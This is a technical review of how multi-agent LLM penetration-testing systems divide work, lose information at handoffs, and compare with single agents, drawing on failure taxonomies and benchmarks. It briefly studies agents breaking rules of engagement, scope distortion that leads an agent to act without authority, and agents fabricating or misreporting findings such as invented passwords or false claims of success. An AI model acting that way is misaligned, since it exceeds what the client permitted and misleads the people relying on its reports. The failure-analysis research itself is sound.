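# Coordination overhead and handoff failures in multi-agent penetration-testing systems

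## How a penetration test is divided among agents

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, which the system's owner commissions to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The British government's guidance on *Vulnerability and penetration testing* distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which looks for potential weaknesses. A penetration test also shows how easy the weaknesses are to exploit, because it attacks the system. Skilled people have traditionally done this work slowly and by hand. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025) cites an industry report that put the average test at 80 hours.

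Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate part or all of penetration testing with large language models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) covers 81 papers, 29 of them from the first half of 2026. Many of the systems split the test among agents, each a language model with its own role. Usually a manager agent plans the test and assigns subtasks to specialist agents that scan, exploit or summarise. Every split creates handoffs, in which a subtask or its results pass from one agent's context to another's. Handoffs let each agent work with less material, but they take time and money and can lose information that the next agent needs.

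### The phases of a test

*AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) divides a penetration test into preparation, implementation and analysis. During preparation, the client and the testers agree in writing on the systems to be tested, the goals, the duration and the risks, such as leaked data or downtime. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, calls the guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a security test "rules of engagement". The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for practitioners, describes defining the scope as one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test.

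Implementation begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers find out which machines exist, which network ports are open and which programs, or services, answer there. Vulnerability analysis compares those services with known types of flaw and with the CVE list, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Exploitation then checks whether a suspected flaw gives access. He and colleagues add two phases for a tester who is already inside. Privilege escalation turns an ordinary account into a more powerful one, and lateral movement leads from one machine to the next. The analysis phase ends in a report with recommended repairs.

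Later phases depend heavily on earlier ones. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a study of how these systems work and perform, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack often needs a detail from early reconnaissance dozens of steps later. They study only black-box tests, in which the tester starts with no inside knowledge of the target. The agents in such a test have only their own findings about the target to work from, so if a finding is lost, an agent has to rediscover it or continue without it.

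### From language model to agent

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so in PentestGPT, an early system, the model suggested steps and a human operator ran the commands and relayed the results. An agent replaces the operator with a program. The program sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model returns an action, such as a request to scan a host. The program runs the scanning tool, appends the output to the history and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model marks the task finished or a preset limit is reached.

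The history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process in one call. Port scans, web pages and error logs fill it quickly. Peng and colleagues note that even when the history fits, models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. This leads to context forgetting, in which an agent fails to use a fact found earlier in the same test. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with a short sample dialogue in which a model reports the target's operating system and address during reconnaissance, then treats both as unknown when exploiting a flaw. Because forgetting can happen without a handoff, as in this single-model dialogue, it is hard to tell from outside whether a lost fact is a coordination problem.

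Researchers also differ on what counts as a separate agent. Peng and colleagues define an agent as a language model with an assigned role, its own context window and the authority to make decisions. The PentestGPT-v2 paper calls its system single-agent although it contains a summariser, while the ARACNE and AutoAttacker papers count the summariser as an agent. The agents in a system often share a backbone model, the language model that drives them. In AutoPentest, all the agents run on GPT-4o and differ in their prompts, reference documents and tools.

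### Why designers split the work

The most practical reason to divide a test among agents is that tool output is long. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, found that the source code of web pages made up the vast majority of the tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) that their agents read. They removed irrelevant page elements before passing the pages to the model. A specialist or summariser agent goes further by reading the raw output in its own context and returning a short account, which keeps the manager's context small.

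Another reason to divide the work is specialisation. Henke gives each specialist a minimal set of tools, reasoning that a model chooses better among few than among many. Zhu and colleagues give each specialist five or six documents about its subject. One agent holding all of these instructions and tools would have less room in its context window for the test. Peng and colleagues warn that even a single elaborate role description can occupy a significant part of that window.

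Another way to divide the work is to separate planning from execution. An agent deep in one line of attack has difficulty abandoning it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single agent that had tried one type of vulnerability struggled to go back and try another. A planner that runs no tools itself can track the overall state of the test and stop an attack that is not working.

All three arguments weaken as models improve. Peng and colleagues observe that more capable backbone models have eased the shortage of context that multi-agent designs were meant to solve, and that single-agent designs are becoming more common. A single agent also avoids coordination overhead, meaning the extra model calls, tokens, time and errors from dividing the work. Dividing the work is worthwhile only where its benefits exceed that overhead, and whether they do has to be measured.

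### A fixed path between roles

Peng and colleagues distinguish two ways of organising collaboration. In the first, which they call the predefined path, the designer fixes the order in which the agents act. VulnBot, for example, always moves from reconnaissance to scanning to exploitation. Within each phase, a planner maintains a Penetration Task Graph, a network of tasks whose arrows show which task depends on which. Other agents turn the tasks into commands and run them. At the end of a phase, a summariser condenses the main results into ordinary prose, and the next phase's planner starts from that summary. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds VulnBot around a smaller, specially trained model and keeps the same three phases.

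This arrangement keeps the current task separate from the rest of the test, and the fixed order gives the model fewer ways to go wrong. Its weakness is that the exploitation phase learns about reconnaissance only through the summaries passed between phases, which may omit a detail that seemed trivial but turns out to matter. Peng and colleagues add that errors build up along a fixed path unless a mechanism detects them and allows a return to an earlier step. The order can also be wrong for the situation, since new access often calls for more reconnaissance.

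Designers can make agents less dependent on the summary by adding shared state, a record outside any one agent's context that several agents read and write, such as a task graph or a list of credentials. It helps only with information that agents write to it and later look up.

### A manager that chooses the next agent

In the other pattern, the agent-allocated path, one agent decides during the test which agent works next. Zhu and colleagues published HPTSA, a system of this kind for web vulnerabilities, in June 2024 and described it as, to their knowledge, the first multi-agent system to carry out meaningful cybersecurity exploits. A planner explored the target website and wrote instructions. A team manager then picked from six specialists: four for individual classes of web flaw, one with an added vulnerability scanner, and a generalist. The manager could also use records of earlier runs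 to send a specialist out again with better instructions. Using GPT-4, HPTSA exploited 42% of 14 recently disclosed vulnerabilities within five attempts, without seeing their descriptions.

One of its recorded runs shows a handoff working as intended. The manager sent two specialists to a content-management system with only general instructions. The second specialist's attacks all failed, but its records pointed to the site's administration page, and the manager gave a third specialist the narrower job of examining the menus there. That specialist found a way in on its first run. However, all three received login details at the start, so no agent had to pass on a password it had discovered during the test.

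AutoPentest, Henke's system, divides the manager's work between two agents, a Planner and a Supervisor. An ordinary program first scans the target and looks up known vulnerabilities for the services it finds. The Planner turns the results into a list of steps. The Supervisor reads the next step and picks one of eight specialists, including ones for enumeration (listing what runs on the target), injection flaws and privilege escalation. The specialist receives its task, the original scan results and the observations of earlier specialists. When it judges the task complete or too difficult, it summarises its observations for the Planner, which revises the plan. The choice of specialist varies, but the route from Planner to Supervisor to specialist and back is fixed.

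*PTFusion*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues, gives the specialists more freedom. Its MasterAgent assigns a broad task to either a ReconAgent or an AttackAgent, which chooses its own tools, keeps its own short history, decides when to stop and then reports a final summary. The designers chose this compromise because they feared that a fully central system would make the manager a bottleneck, and that agents without a common objective would duplicate tasks or act against each other. The agents share a graph of hosts, ports and vulnerabilities, which grows as the test proceeds.

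A manager can adapt to surprises better than a fixed path can, but the system then depends heavily on it. After many rounds, the manager must process a large amount of reported material. Peng and colleagues warn that if it forms a false belief, the whole system can follow it into a dead end and have trouble recovering. They also expect more complicated teams to lose more information in communication.

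### What a handoff has to carry

Shen and colleagues list four things that must survive the passage between stages of a test: the vulnerabilities found, the exploits selected, details of the target and the context of the current session. They also ask for a structured format, so that the next module can read the result reliably. Spelled out for a team of agents, the contents look like this:

- The hosts and services found so far, with addresses and version numbers, and the connections between them. Wang and colleagues observe that the links between ports, services and vulnerabilities are what disappears "during handovers".
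- Credentials, and where they work. A password without the name of the machine that accepts it is half a finding.
- Session state: which logins and remote connections are still open, and with what rights.
- Failed attempts and the apparent reason for each. "The login test failed" means one thing if the password was wrong and another if the server was down.
- Confidence. A flaw that an agent infers from a version number is a guess. A validated finding is a reported vulnerability that a working test against the target has confirmed.
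- The permitted scope, including machines and actions that the rules of engagement exclude. This has to reach every agent that can touch the target, since a specialist that sees only its own subtask cannot work out the limits for itself.

A handoff cannot include everything, because a complete record would fill the receiver's context window and defeat the purpose of splitting the work. Some designs shorten the material by a fixed rule before any agent assesses it. When a command's output in AutoPentest exceeds 30,000 characters, the specialist sees only the first 3,000 and the last 3,000. It then writes its summary without the middle of the output, even if that part contains a decisive line.

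### Four ways in which coordination fails

Information is lost when one agent finds a fact that another agent needs but never receives. For example, a reconnaissance specialist might find a working test account in an old backup file but mention only open ports in its summary. When the exploitation specialist reaches the login page, it has no account to try and gives up.

An agent duplicates work when it repeats a scan or attempt because it does not know that another agent has already made it. Two specialists might each spend twenty minutes scanning the same file server because neither one's instructions mention the other's scan. Some repetition is deliberate. HPTSA's manager reruns specialists with more detailed instructions, and a second run can succeed where the first did not. A count of repeated actions therefore overstates duplicated work unless it excludes deliberate repeats.

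A manager can misroute a subtask by calling an unsuitable agent or by failing to call a suitable one. For example, a manager that sees a search form might call the injection specialist, which tries one input after another. If the actual flaw is that any user can open other customers' invoices, the access-control specialist is needed but never called. The risk grows when only one role can use a particular tool. In AutoPentest, only the enumeration specialist can query the vulnerability database, so if another specialist discovers a new version number, the Supervisor has to recognise that the work should go back to enumeration.

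In a delegation loop, agents keep assigning, rejecting or repeating work without progress until a limit stops them. For instance, a manager asks the exploitation specialist to test a mail server. The specialist returns the task because the server's software version is missing. The reconnaissance specialist reports that its scan is complete, and the manager resends the original task.

These failures can cause one another. If a summary omits a failed attempt, the manager may order the same attempt again. The log will then show duplicated work, or even a loop, although the original fault was lost information.

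### Where researchers test these systems

Peng and colleagues count five types of benchmark, two of which matter most for coordination. One is the capture-the-flag challenge. Its makers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable machine or web application, and a tester solves the challenge by finding the flag. Henke, for example, tested AutoPentest on three machines from Hack The Box, a training platform, and gave the system only a target to attack. Such challenges are easy to repeat and score. But solutions to older ones may be in a model's training data, so Henke used only machines released after GPT-4o's training cutoff. According to He and colleagues, a score of solved or unsolved cannot separate real ability from a good fit to the benchmark, and these challenges tend to overestimate how well a system would do in the real world. A test on one small target may also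 need few handoffs, so a team of agents can score well even if its handoffs are poor.

The other setting is a multi-host test network, in which several connected machines stand in for an organisation. An agent has to gain access to one machine, collect what it finds there and use it to reach others. Henke describes an experiment in which the researchers Happe and Cito started their system inside a Microsoft Windows network and counted the user accounts it took over. A planner chose the tasks and an executor carried them out. Handoffs are much harder in these networks, because a credential found on one machine may be useless there but open another many steps later. The tests also take longer, and they are harder to score because a system can make real progress without reaching the final goal. Happe and Cito ran their experiment six times, too few to tell a design flaw from bad luck with any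 confidence.

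## What general taxonomies of multi-agent failure predict

Six runs of one system cannot show how teams of agents usually fail, but several research groups have classified the failures in larger collections of runs from other kinds of work. Much of this research builds on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They developed it from traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a run. None of the traces comes from a penetration test, so MAST can suggest where a team of penetration-testing agents will fail, but only logs of such tests can confirm it. Some of that evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who counted root causes of failure in penetration tests, and Deng and colleagues, who coded traces from them.

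### Fourteen failure modes

Six experts studied 150 traces of coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without fixed categories, note what they see and merge their notes until new material adds nothing. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories. Annotators who applied the definitions independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play the staff of a software company. The model's agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

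| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | An agent breaks a stated requirement |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | An agent acts outside its role |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent needlessly redoes a finished step |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Recent messages drop out of the context |
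| | Unawareness of termination conditions | 12.4% | Agents do not recognise when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts without reason |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent proceeds on unclear information |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | Agents drift away from the objective |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent does not pass on a fact that others need |
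| | Ignored input | 1.9% | An agent disregards what another agent told it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | 6.2% | Agents stop before they reach the goal |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks the result properly |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | An agent checks the result and gets it wrong |

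The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all failure labels, not of runs. A run can carry several labels, and the table does not show what fraction of runs repeated a step. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes older figures for the three categories (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), from an earlier version of MAST with just over 200 traces.

Three of the modes correspond closely to information lost at a handoff: loss of history, withholding and ignored input. Together they make up only about 5.6% of the labels. Lost information may be a bigger problem in penetration testing than this share suggests, because agents that write a program together can usually reread the code, so a fact missing from a message may still be in the files. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. Cemri and colleagues saw withholding almost only in failed runs, whereas verification failures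 were common in successful runs too.

The counts for the rare modes are also the least trustworthy. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.4, relabel 851 of the published traces using MAST's judging procedure. Its labels matched the original ones with a macro-F1 of 0.363, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and false labels and gives every mode equal weight. Two capable models can therefore follow the same procedure and disagree widely about which modes a trace contains.

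### From a design to its likely failures

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that MAST does not help designers predict which failures each design will produce, because it describes failures without connecting them to choices such as who delegates to whom. They attempted their own predictions, writing down in advance how they expected five ways of coordinating the same model to affect its forecasts on 100 prediction-market questions. Three of the five predictions held, but no difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

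Liu and colleagues sorted the 851 traces by topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom, and found that the mix of failures differed between topologies far more than chance would explain. Withheld and ignored information stood out in layered pipelines, where each stage passes its results only forward, while verification failures stood out in centralised teams, where a hub directs the workers. By analogy, VulnBot's fixed path would be especially prone to losing facts, and a manager-led system such as AutoPentest to accepting false results.

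That prediction is useful but tentative. In the MAST traces, the topology depends on the framework, so some other feature of a framework could have produced the pattern. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues built several topologies in a single codebase and collected 408 further traces. They report the same tendencies there, but only qualitatively.

### Errors that a group fails to correct

MAST records that a problem occurred in a run, but not how a wrong belief spreads from agent to agent or what happens when one of them objects. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) published a taxonomy that covers both in October, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built it from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered the same question, read one another's answers and revised their own, usually for up to five rounds. The questions came from medicine, finance,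 ethics, programming and other fields.

The taxonomy has six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Recovery is its main addition. MAST has a single mode for ignored input, while Pitre and colleagues distinguish corrections that the group never adopts, adopts but later reverses, or applies without checking whether the error is gone. They found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%.

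Of 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But agents kept to a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a better one in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. This gap is large, though part of it may come from the labelling, since the instructions presupposed a failure only for the failed debates. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences. The gap also fits the warning by Peng and colleagues about managers that form false beliefs.

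The debate data provide little evidence about handoffs. Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of the 3,211 debates, but their agents saw one another's answers and explanations in every round, so they had few opportunities to withhold anything. A specialist in a penetration test sees only what the manager or a summary passes on. Pitre and colleagues note that their data do not fully cover shared records or long tasks in which agents interact through files, tools and memory, and a penetration test is usually a task of this kind.

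### Six failures in one laboratory test

An invented example shows where the MAST failure modes could occur. A team of agents tests a laboratory network with a web server and a database server. The owner allows attacks on both but forbids changes to stored data. A manager passes subtasks and results between three specialists. The reconnaissance specialist finds an old configuration file on the web server that contains an account name and password for the database server. The scanning specialist then looks for known flaws. Two phases after the discovery, the exploitation specialist needs to log in to the database server.

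All six applications of MAST below are analogies from other kinds of work. Findings from penetration-testing systems themselves are labeled as such.

Information withholding could stop the attack at the start. The reconnaissance specialist reports open ports and program versions but leaves out the password, because nothing yet indicates that it will matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that diagnose failures of computer services. These agents must summarise their findings before they know which ones matter, so they may discard the decisive one. In the paper's experiments, agents seldom ignored evidence that had reached their context; much more often, the evidence never reached it.

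Alternatively, the manager receives the password but loses that part of its history when the program shortens an overfull context. The design of AutoPentest, a penetration-testing system, offers some support for this, though the evidence doesn't come from its logs. Its fixed rule for shortening long command output could remove a password in the same way.

Ignored input would occur later, after the manager had included the password in the exploitation specialist's instructions. The specialist would spend its turns on a suspected software flaw instead of using the password. In the closest penetration-testing log, the recorded run of HPTSA, the manager did the opposite and acted on a failed specialist's records. One successful run cannot show how often agents ignore such information.

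Step repetition is the most common failure mode in MAST. It would occur in this test if the manager lost the password and sent a specialist to search the web server again. An annotator should be more hesitant to call repetition a failure here than in a coding task, because the second search might find the configuration file again and recover the password.

A missing stop condition can do more damage. An exploitation specialist without the password may start guessing. If it does not recognise when to give up, it continues until it reaches a preset limit or the database server locks the account, after which even the correct password fails.

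Even if every handoff preserves a password, weak verification could keep the system from using it. Suppose the specialist tries the database password on the web server and reports it as invalid when it fails. The manager could ask which machine the specialist tried, but agents rarely question one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own private files and tools, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The specialist could also make the reverse error and mistake an ordinary server response for a successful login, leading the manager to report an unvalidated vulnerability.

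### How quickly facts disappear

A small chance of loss at each handoff can add up to a large one. If the team works along a fixed path instead of under a manager, the login details pass through four handoffs: from the reconnaissance specialist to that phase's summariser, then to the scanning planner, the scanning summariser, and finally the exploitation planner. Suppose each handoff keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

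If each handoff preserves a fact with probability 0.9 and losses are independent, the fact survives four handoffs with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A login needs three facts: the account name, the password and the machine that accepts them. A loss rate that looks tolerable at a single handoff would therefore leave the exploitation phase with complete login details in only about 28% of tests (0.66³).

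Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each loss is independent of the others, which is doubtful. The three facts are next to each other in one file, so a summariser may well keep or drop them together. If it always does, the probability that all three survive is 0.66, the same as for one. If limited space in a short summary means that keeping one fact makes it more likely that another is dropped, the probability that all three survive can fall below 0.28.

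Losses at successive handoffs are probably correlated as well, because a fact that looks important to one summariser will tend to look important to the next. Suppose half of all facts are conspicuous and always survive, while the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first handoff is still 0.9, but after four handoffs 70% of the facts remain, compared with 66% if every fact had a 0.9 chance of surviving each handoff. Only 41% of the inconspicuous facts, which could easily include a password in an old configuration file, remain.

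Shared state gives information a route around the chain of summaries. If the reconnaissance specialist records login details in a credential list with probability 0.9, and the exploitation planner consults the list with probability 0.9, the planner gets them from the list with probability 0.81, however many phases lie between. The details are lost only if the list and the summaries both fail. If they fail independently, the details arrive with probability 1 − (0.34 × 0.19), or about 0.93. A list with one entry per login also keeps the account, password and machine together.

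Rediscovery also helps, but it duplicates work. If agents rediscover a missing fact half the time, the probability of having any one fact rises from 0.66 to 0.83. A fair comparison should also allow for a single agent losing facts, since context forgetting occurs even without handoffs.

### Expiry, changed targets and scope

Information that one agent hands off correctly can expire before another agent uses it. Suppose the reconnaissance specialist had found a login token that was valid for thirty minutes, and the scanning phase took an hour. The login would fail even though no agent withheld, forgot or ignored anything. MAST has no failure mode for this case.

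It also has no mode for a target that earlier actions have altered, such as the locked account in the invented test or a service that crashes during a scan. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a measurement of a similar effect in software maintenance. In ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same program, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the benchmark reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it. A penetration test may well be more sensitive to this effect, because its agents deliberately disturb the target and cannot simply reset it.

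Scope limits fit poorly into MAST. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule falls under the MAST mode for disobeying the task specification. But if the manager forgets to tell the exploitation specialist that stored data must stay unchanged, the specialist can follow every instruction it received and still violate the rules of engagement. An annotator could label the manager's omission as information withholding, the same category as failing to pass on a port number. The run might also count as a success, because the agents reached their goal.

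The taxonomy by Shekkizhar and colleagues, also from October 2026, fills part of this gap. One of its 20 modes is scope distortion, in which a delegated subtask drops, narrows or broadens a limit, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, and an agent then acts without authority. Another concerns temporal validity. A third is a confident false claim that something is missing, as when a final document describes a file as "not provided" although another agent has it and nobody asked. A close parallel would be a penetration-test report wrongly stating that the team had found no credentials. However, the agents in this study represent different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests. A penetration-testing team works for one client, so these failures may occur at quite different rates.

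### Symptoms and causes

Most of the failures in the invented test would end the log with the same entry, a report from the exploitation specialist that it has no working account. An annotator reading back from there might find a missing password, a repeated search and a locked account, and could label all three, but the labels would not show which correction would have let the test succeed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize MAST by name, arguing that someone who labels a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Cemri and colleagues did go beyond labelling when they changed the design of existing systems and obtained improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. But such an experiment tests a change to the whole system and does not establish why a particular run failed.

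Research on failure attribution is meant to provide that missing step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned a failed run into a success. Everything before the mistake stays unchanged, and the run continues from the corrected action. When several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. In the laboratory test, an investigator would add the password to the reconnaissance report and continue from that point. If the exploitation specialist then logged in, the omission was decisive.

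Decisive errors are clearly defined but hard to identify in a transcript. Three experts searched for them in failed runs of 127 systems. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. They judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the systems. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

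Later methods have done better, at least on simpler traces. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on multi-agent traces because attribution on single-agent ones is nearly saturated. Long traces have been particularly difficult. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that step accuracy on the 2025 benchmark averaged around 15% for traces of about 10 steps and fell almost to zero near 100 steps, a length that a penetration test can easily reach. Its own method raised step accuracy by at most 8.27%. The paper also notes that agents can often look up a missing fact later, whereas a fabricated one continues to mislead them. In a handoff, a reconnaissance report with an invented password could therefore do more harm than one with no password.

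The more direct answer to the objection is to change a step and rerun the system. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accepts a diagnosis only if the change affects the outcome on replay. But a change that affects the outcome may not be at the earliest cause. For example, giving the exploitation specialist the password would make the laboratory test succeed even if the fault was in the reconnaissance report two phases earlier.

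Some failures also have no single decisive step. If the password is missing and the account is locked, an investigator has to repair both. If two specialists each saw the configuration file and neither mentioned it, repairing either report is enough. Instead of ranking individual steps, *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) returns sets of repairs, which can express both situations.

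A replay can diverge from the original run if the snapshot it starts from omits part of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment and restored copies whose checksums matched the originals. The environment simulated tool failures at random moments. With a failure rate of 5%, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and with a rate of 20% it differed in 20. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 continuations matched.

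Replaying a penetration test requires the same care with the target. If failed guesses have already locked the account, the run will still fail when the specialist is given the correct password, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the missing password did not matter. The replay has to begin before the guesses, with the servers restored to their state at that moment. This is feasible in a laboratory network of virtual machines, but rarely in a client's live network.

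## Controlled comparisons of single agents and agent teams

To find out whether a single agent would have done better than a team that failed, researchers have to give both the same tasks, model and tools, because the team's log only shows what went wrong between its agents. At least two groups have run this comparison for offensive security, but their experiments are small. The larger experiments cover other kinds of work.

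### Results from other kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent team, agents worked separately and a final stage simply joined their answers. The centralised team had a manager, the decentralised team debated as equals, and the hybrid team had a manager but also let the other agents exchange some messages directly. Every arrangement had the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent.

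On average the teams scored 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, a centralised team raised the mean score from 0.349 to 0.631. In Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than the single agent, and the independent agents scored 70% lower. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, before a third crafted the wall.

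A penetration test includes both parallel and sequential work. Several agents can scan ten hosts at once, but an attack that needs a password from one machine to enter the next has to proceed in order. Of the six benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that includes some security work, is the closest to penetration testing. The centralised team scored 19% below the single agent on it, and the independent agents scored 2% above. Each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks, so the 19% loss is only suggestive and the 2% gain is far too small to be meaningful.

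Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams are no longer worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical term behind the rule is only marginally significant under their stricter tests, although the rule fitted 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations in software engineering and command-line work.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to outperform a team. Let C be everything the single agent has read, M the messages that a team passes on after reading the same material, and Y the correct answer. Because the team writes M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C). The lowest error rate achievable from C is also no higher than the lowest achievable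 from M, because an agent that has C could write the messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of C, which context forgetting prevents. It also assumes that the single agent and the team start from the same C. In a penetration test they do not, because agents choose what to probe, and three agents can collect facts that one would never have seen. The inequality implies that a handoff can lose information about what the team already knows but cannot add any. Only measurement can determine whether the team discovers enough extra to make up for the loss.

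Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require combining several facts. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct answers and a sequential team, in which each agent passes its result to the next, averaged 37.9%. The sequential team did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, and when the researchers badly corrupted the text, for instance by replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones. Debating agents were almost as accurate as the single agent at 10,000 tokens. Noisy scanner output might favour a team in the same way as corrupted text, but the experiment did not test this because its agents used no tools.

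General experiments from the second half of 2026 had mixed results. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent with the same number of model calls differed by 1.5 percentage points, well within chance. *CUAWright* (2026) reports no gain from adding a planner and a verifier to an agent that operates a computer, and notes that newer models such as GPT-5.5 already check their own answers. But in *SwarmBench* (2026), a team beat a single agent of equal cost on three of four types of task. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team that spent $300 on speeding up a program made it 2.13 times as fast, while a single agent that spent the same amount made it 1.65 times as fast.

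### Five arrangements, twenty targets

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, applied this kind of experiment to security testing. They built 20 targets, 10 web services and 10 compiled programs that answer over a network. Each target had one known flaw, and no two flaws were of the same type. Five arrangements of agents attacked every target with each of three backbone models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), once with the target's source code and once without it, for a total of 600 runs.

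Every arrangement used the same prompts, tools and budget per run. In each, agents listed the types of flaw they suspected, then tried to prove one with a working attack. A run counted as a validated detection if the agents identified the right flaw and the attack worked. An ordinary program checked both conditions, so a language model's claim of success was not enough.

| Arrangement | Claims it tests | With source code | Without | Overall | Median time to a validated finding | Cost per validated finding |
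|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its whole list, in order, until one works | 68.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% | 53 s | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents | Three whole lists | 75.0% | 53.3% | 64.2% | 112 s | $0.143 |
| Three voting agents | The claim with the most votes, then the runner-up | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.8% | 98 s | $0.212 |
| Central manager | The first claim on the manager's list | 53.3% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 111 s | $0.115 |
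| Hybrid | The manager's first claim and one alternative | 71.7% | 31.7% | 51.7% | 169 s | $0.155 |

The independent agents did best and the central manager worst. David and Gervais compared the arrangements target by target and resampled the 20 targets 10,000 times to see how much these gaps depend on the choice of targets. Without source code, the independent agents beat the single agent by 20.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 33.3). With source code, they led by 6.7 points (0.0 to 15.0), so they may have no real advantage in that condition. They beat the central manager by 33.3 points without source code (18.3 to 48.3) and by 21.7 with it (6.7 to 38.3).

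The paper gives no paired interval for the most important comparison here, between the single agent and the central manager. Without source code, the separate intervals are 16.7–51.7% for the single agent and 8.3–35.0% for the central manager, which overlap widely. A paired interval would probably be narrower, because a target that is hard for one arrangement tends to be hard for the other.

The results only partly fit Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb. The independent agents gained more where the single agent was weak (33%) than where it was strong (68%), but the central manager did worse than the single agent in both conditions.

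The single agent was much cheaper and faster. Multiplying the cost per finding by the number of findings gives about $3.50 for the single agent's 120 runs, which produced 61 validated findings, and about $11 for the independent agents' 120 runs, which produced 77. Each of the 16 additional findings cost about 47 cents, about eight times the single agent's average. That amount is negligible for a client who wants to know about every flaw, but the ratio matters more on large targets, where a run can cost many dollars.

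The arrangement of agents also affected validated detection less than the test conditions did. Validated detection was 34 points higher with source code than without, and 49 points higher for web services than for compiled programs. It differed by at most 4.5 points among the three models.

### How many guesses each arrangement gets

The central manager's poor result does not by itself show that managers hurt performance, because the experiment also changed whether the system could try a second claim. When the single agent's first claim fails, it moves on to the second. The central manager also writes an ordered list of claims but passes only the first to an exploitation specialist, so the run fails if that attack fails. A validator rechecks any successful attack but cannot send the team back to try another claim.

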